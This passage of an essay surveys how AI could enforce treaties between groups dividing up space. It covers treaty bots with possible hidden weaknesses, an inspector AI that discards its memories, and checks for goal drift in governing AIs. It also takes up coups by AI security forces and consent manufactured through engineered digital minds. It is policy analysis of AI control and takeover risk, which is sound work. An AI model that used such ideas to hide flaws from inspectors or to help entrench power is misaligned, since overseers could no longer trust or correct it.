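2. Make sure that all police and military machines obey the constitution, and stop anyone from building ones that don't.
3. Store copies of the AI in several places, so that no single attack can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check whether the AIs now in charge still have the same goals.

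The essay compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way, but each would have to verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty.

Bostrom and Shulman call such enforcers "treaty bots". Two parties who distrust each other could build one together and make it easy for both to understand, but this fails if one party hides a weakness that the other can't spot. Alternatively, the less capable party could design the bot and the more capable one could inspect it. The stronger party then can't hide a weakness in the design, but the weaker one may not be able to build a good enough bot. Both methods therefore work best before one party gets far ahead. If many identical copies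 of a bot are kept, an attack that defeats one may defeat them all.

The bots could also help with inspection. Somebody has to check that no group is torturing people inside its own share, but groups may not want outsiders looking. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector that can see everything, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories. All parties could read its source code beforehand. It would still need a definition of harm that covers cases like OldSteve's. Better encryption might also make some crimes easier to hide.

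Bostrom and Shulman think AI will be more helpful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them. A treaty bot could enforce minority rights or a ban on war, but it could also keep a tyrant in power. If the Settlers pushed through a bad deal while they were ahead, good enforcement would make it last longer.

### Is a galaxy easier to defend than to take?

Groups would depend less on treaty bots if each could protect its own share. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) gives a physical reason to think they could. Invaders must brake on arrival and can't count on help at the destination, so they have to carry braking fuel and spend extra energy accelerating it at the start. By the relativistic rocket equation, a ship that travels at half the speed of light and expels exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light needs about 240 kilograms of braking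 fuel for every kilogram that arrives.

A missile doesn't have to brake, so destroying things in another galaxy should take far fewer resources than capturing them. Defence may therefore protect a group better against thieves than against people who simply want to hurt it. Defence would also be of little use against Cederborg's fanatics if they tortured only minds in their own territory, because their own strong borders would keep rescuers out.

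The Preservers want their galaxy left untouched, but defending it would presumably require sensors, weapons and power stations. If it were left empty, anyone could move in as easily as the first settlers moved into all the other galaxies. The Preservers would have to accept some machinery or rely on someone else to guard the border.

In orbit around Earth, everything is close together and moving fast, and military writers disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that advances in military technology, logistics and surveillance favour attackers. Townsend, in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, argues that the common belief in offence dominance is mistaken and is making an arms race worse. We can learn little from either argument about war between galaxies, where distances are far greater, but a conflict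 near Earth could decide who reaches those galaxies first.

Some dangers would cross any border. Vacuum decay, for example, is a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* examines how much energy it would take to start a galactic catastrophe of this kind. If one group could start it alone, the others would have good reason to inspect that group's share, however much they wanted to respect its independence. But signals between stars take years or longer, which limits how closely any common government could supervise the groups.

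### When one actor becomes much stronger

A group could gain overwhelming power without attacking anyone. According to *how to make the future better*, unclaimed resources in the solar system could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. A country or company that claimed them during a brief technological lead might permanently outgrow everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman think a race to grow this large is more likely than an immediate attack, which would involve serious losses. The winner of the race could then coerce others with little effort.

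In the running example, suppose the Expanders gain complete control before the parliament meets. If the talks fail, they get E, which is worth 1 to them, so no deal can improve on it. If the parliament has already agreed on M, they will keep the agreement only if they want to or something still prevents them from breaking it. A treaty bot could stop them from breaking it if it already controlled their military machines. Bostrom and Shulman would require several parts of society to jointly supervise and control any AI security force, to reduce the risk of a coup.

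The winner might also be generous. Shulman and Bostrom favour a more lopsided version of the earlier 99/1 split. Digital minds that are extremely efficient at turning resources into wellbeing would get 99.99% of resources, and humans would get 0.01%, which they might still find more than 90% as good as having everything. Since the powerful side gives up so little, it has less reason to break this deal than an even split. But a ruler who doesn't care about humans at all might still prefer to have the extra 0.01%.

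Shulman and Bostrom suggest making the compromise more secure by creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. The worry is that this manufactures consent. Shulman and Bostrom ask how we would feel about genetically engineering children to respect their parents' institutions. Most people would probably find that more troubling than teaching children to respect them. Ramsahoye warned that dictators could use the same method, and Forethought notes that a regime sure that nobody will ever rebel doesn't need to watch its citizens.

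Forethought thinks people who seize power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, though a dictator might still reflect and hand over power. *Convergence and Compromise* lists concentrated power among the obstacles to a good compromise, along with extinction, uncontrolled competition that leaves nobody choosing the future, and false ideas that spread easily and are hard to abandon. Forethought also mentions people voting to show loyalty to their side, and the threats and majority bans discussed earlier. Good enforcement could help against threats, but it can't make people vote on the merits of a proposal.

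### Deciding early and deciding late

Forethought uses a broad definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden and two co-authors, in which an event locks something in if it removes much of the uncertainty about how that thing will turn out. This includes cases where a ruler could change course but never will. Under this definition, the first division of the galaxies might lock in most of the future if galaxies are easy to defend. "Finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when the ships left, an auction would favour whoever was richest, and even a more principled rule could be a bad one.

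There might not be much time to choose. Forethought estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it would take minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

The same bargaining rule can give very different results depending on when the bargaining happens. Forethought makes this point about people who have a few easily satisfied needs and a weaker, linear interest in everything else. Suppose the Settlers value a comfortable life near home at almost 1 and the rest of the universe at only another 0.1, so that their utility from a share *x* is 1 − e^(−500*x*) + 0.1*x*. If they bargain before either side has anything, with a group of equal weight whose utility is linear in its share, the Nash solution gives the Settlers about 1.3% of the universe. If they already have their comfortable life before bargaining, the two groups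 bargain only over the extra galaxies, and the Nash solution gives the Settlers half of those galaxies, no matter how little they value them.

The linear group in this example should want to bargain early, and so should anyone who suspects they are about to lose power. As with CEV, people may also find it easier to agree on a fair procedure before they know whom it will favour.

But an early decision has to rely on what people understand at the time, and they might not notice later if it was a mistake. Forethought worries that people will use new technology to make their own beliefs unshakeable, perhaps to prove their loyalty to a religion or a party. Bostrom and Shulman advise particular caution about changes that would remove the desire to reverse them. Allowing constitutional amendments does little good if everyone who might have wanted one has removed that desire in themselves.

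### The long reflection and viatopia

MacAskill and Ord used to recommend a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a flourishing society would be before committing itself. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) now prefers a more general aim he calls "viatopia", a society on track for a near-best future even if it doesn't yet know what that future is. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. He no longer wants to assume that the process must be long, since superintelligent AI might do an enormous amount of thinking quickly.

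He defines a best feasible outcome as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well history could go, judged from today. A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. For example, if the only alternative were an outcome worth nothing, a society with a 60% chance of reaching a best feasible outcome would qualify, but one with a 40% chance would not. A viatopia might have material abundance, little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war and trade peacefully. It should also keep many futures possible and help better arguments win.

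In the comments, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's partial answer is his example of lost travellers, who don't know where to go but can still see that they should climb to higher ground. This is convincing for things nearly every group needs, such as protection from catastrophe, but less so for the rules of debate. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so somebody would have to decide when the better ones had won.

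Mathers also noticed that the essay didn't mention concentration of wealth or power. A third commenter suggested using markets, along with taxes and laws against monopoly, to let a good future emerge without anyone designing it. Ord replied that even a perfectly working market guarantees only Pareto efficiency, and that a Pareto-efficient world can be wonderful for one person and miserable for 8 billion. Markets could lead to a much better result after a large redistribution, but most of the improvement would come from the redistribution, so people would still have to decide the initial shares.

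### Agreements that run out

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) proposes reaching a long reflection in small steps. Once human-level AI exists and does what its developers intend, the leading country could invite representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution, covering matters such as the rights of AIs and who gets which resources in space. If a month isn't enough, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. Governments would have to commit to much less than a pause lasting centuries, and they could decide how much more time they need when they know more.

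Giving each country one vote raises the question of membership again. If the Preservers are 15% of the population in every country, they might not get a single representative. A small state would also have as much influence as a very large one.

A commenter, Jacob Watts, objected that a month followed by a year also describes gradual lock-in. MacAskill describes this danger too, calling it "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, and then another 40. After 30 such periods, each twice as long as the last, it would have ruled for more than 10 billion years. If it had a 99% chance of surviving each period, it would have a 74% chance of surviving them all. If it had a 90% chance each time, its chance of surviving them all would be only 4%.

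Much depends on what happens when a temporary agreement expires. A temporary constitution would probably have to ban launches to other galaxies, because nobody could call the ships back. If the ban stays in force until everyone agrees to lift it, the baseline becomes "nobody settles space", which gave the Preservers exactly what they wanted in the earlier table. If the ban ends unless everyone renews it, the Expanders can refuse and start launching. If a majority decides, the Settlers win. The groups could instead agree in advance to hold a population-weighted lottery if the talks fail, which would give all three a reason to accept M. But the lottery would bring back the problem of Cederborg's fanatics, and somebody would have to make the losers respect the result.

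People propose new agreements partly because existing law is limited. Bostrom and Shulman argue that today's territorial and property arrangements do not provide a stable framework, because the overwhelming majority of future resources lie in space, even counting only the solar system. They want governments to supplement the Outer Space Treaty to reduce the risk that competition for those resources leads to conflict or unsafe AI development. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on governing space, and several think tanks already study its legal and military aspects.

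Access to space may become less equal. A Forethought podcast discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the US could use this lead to keep rivals out of space. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking American systems, firing lasers from the ground or attacking launch sites.
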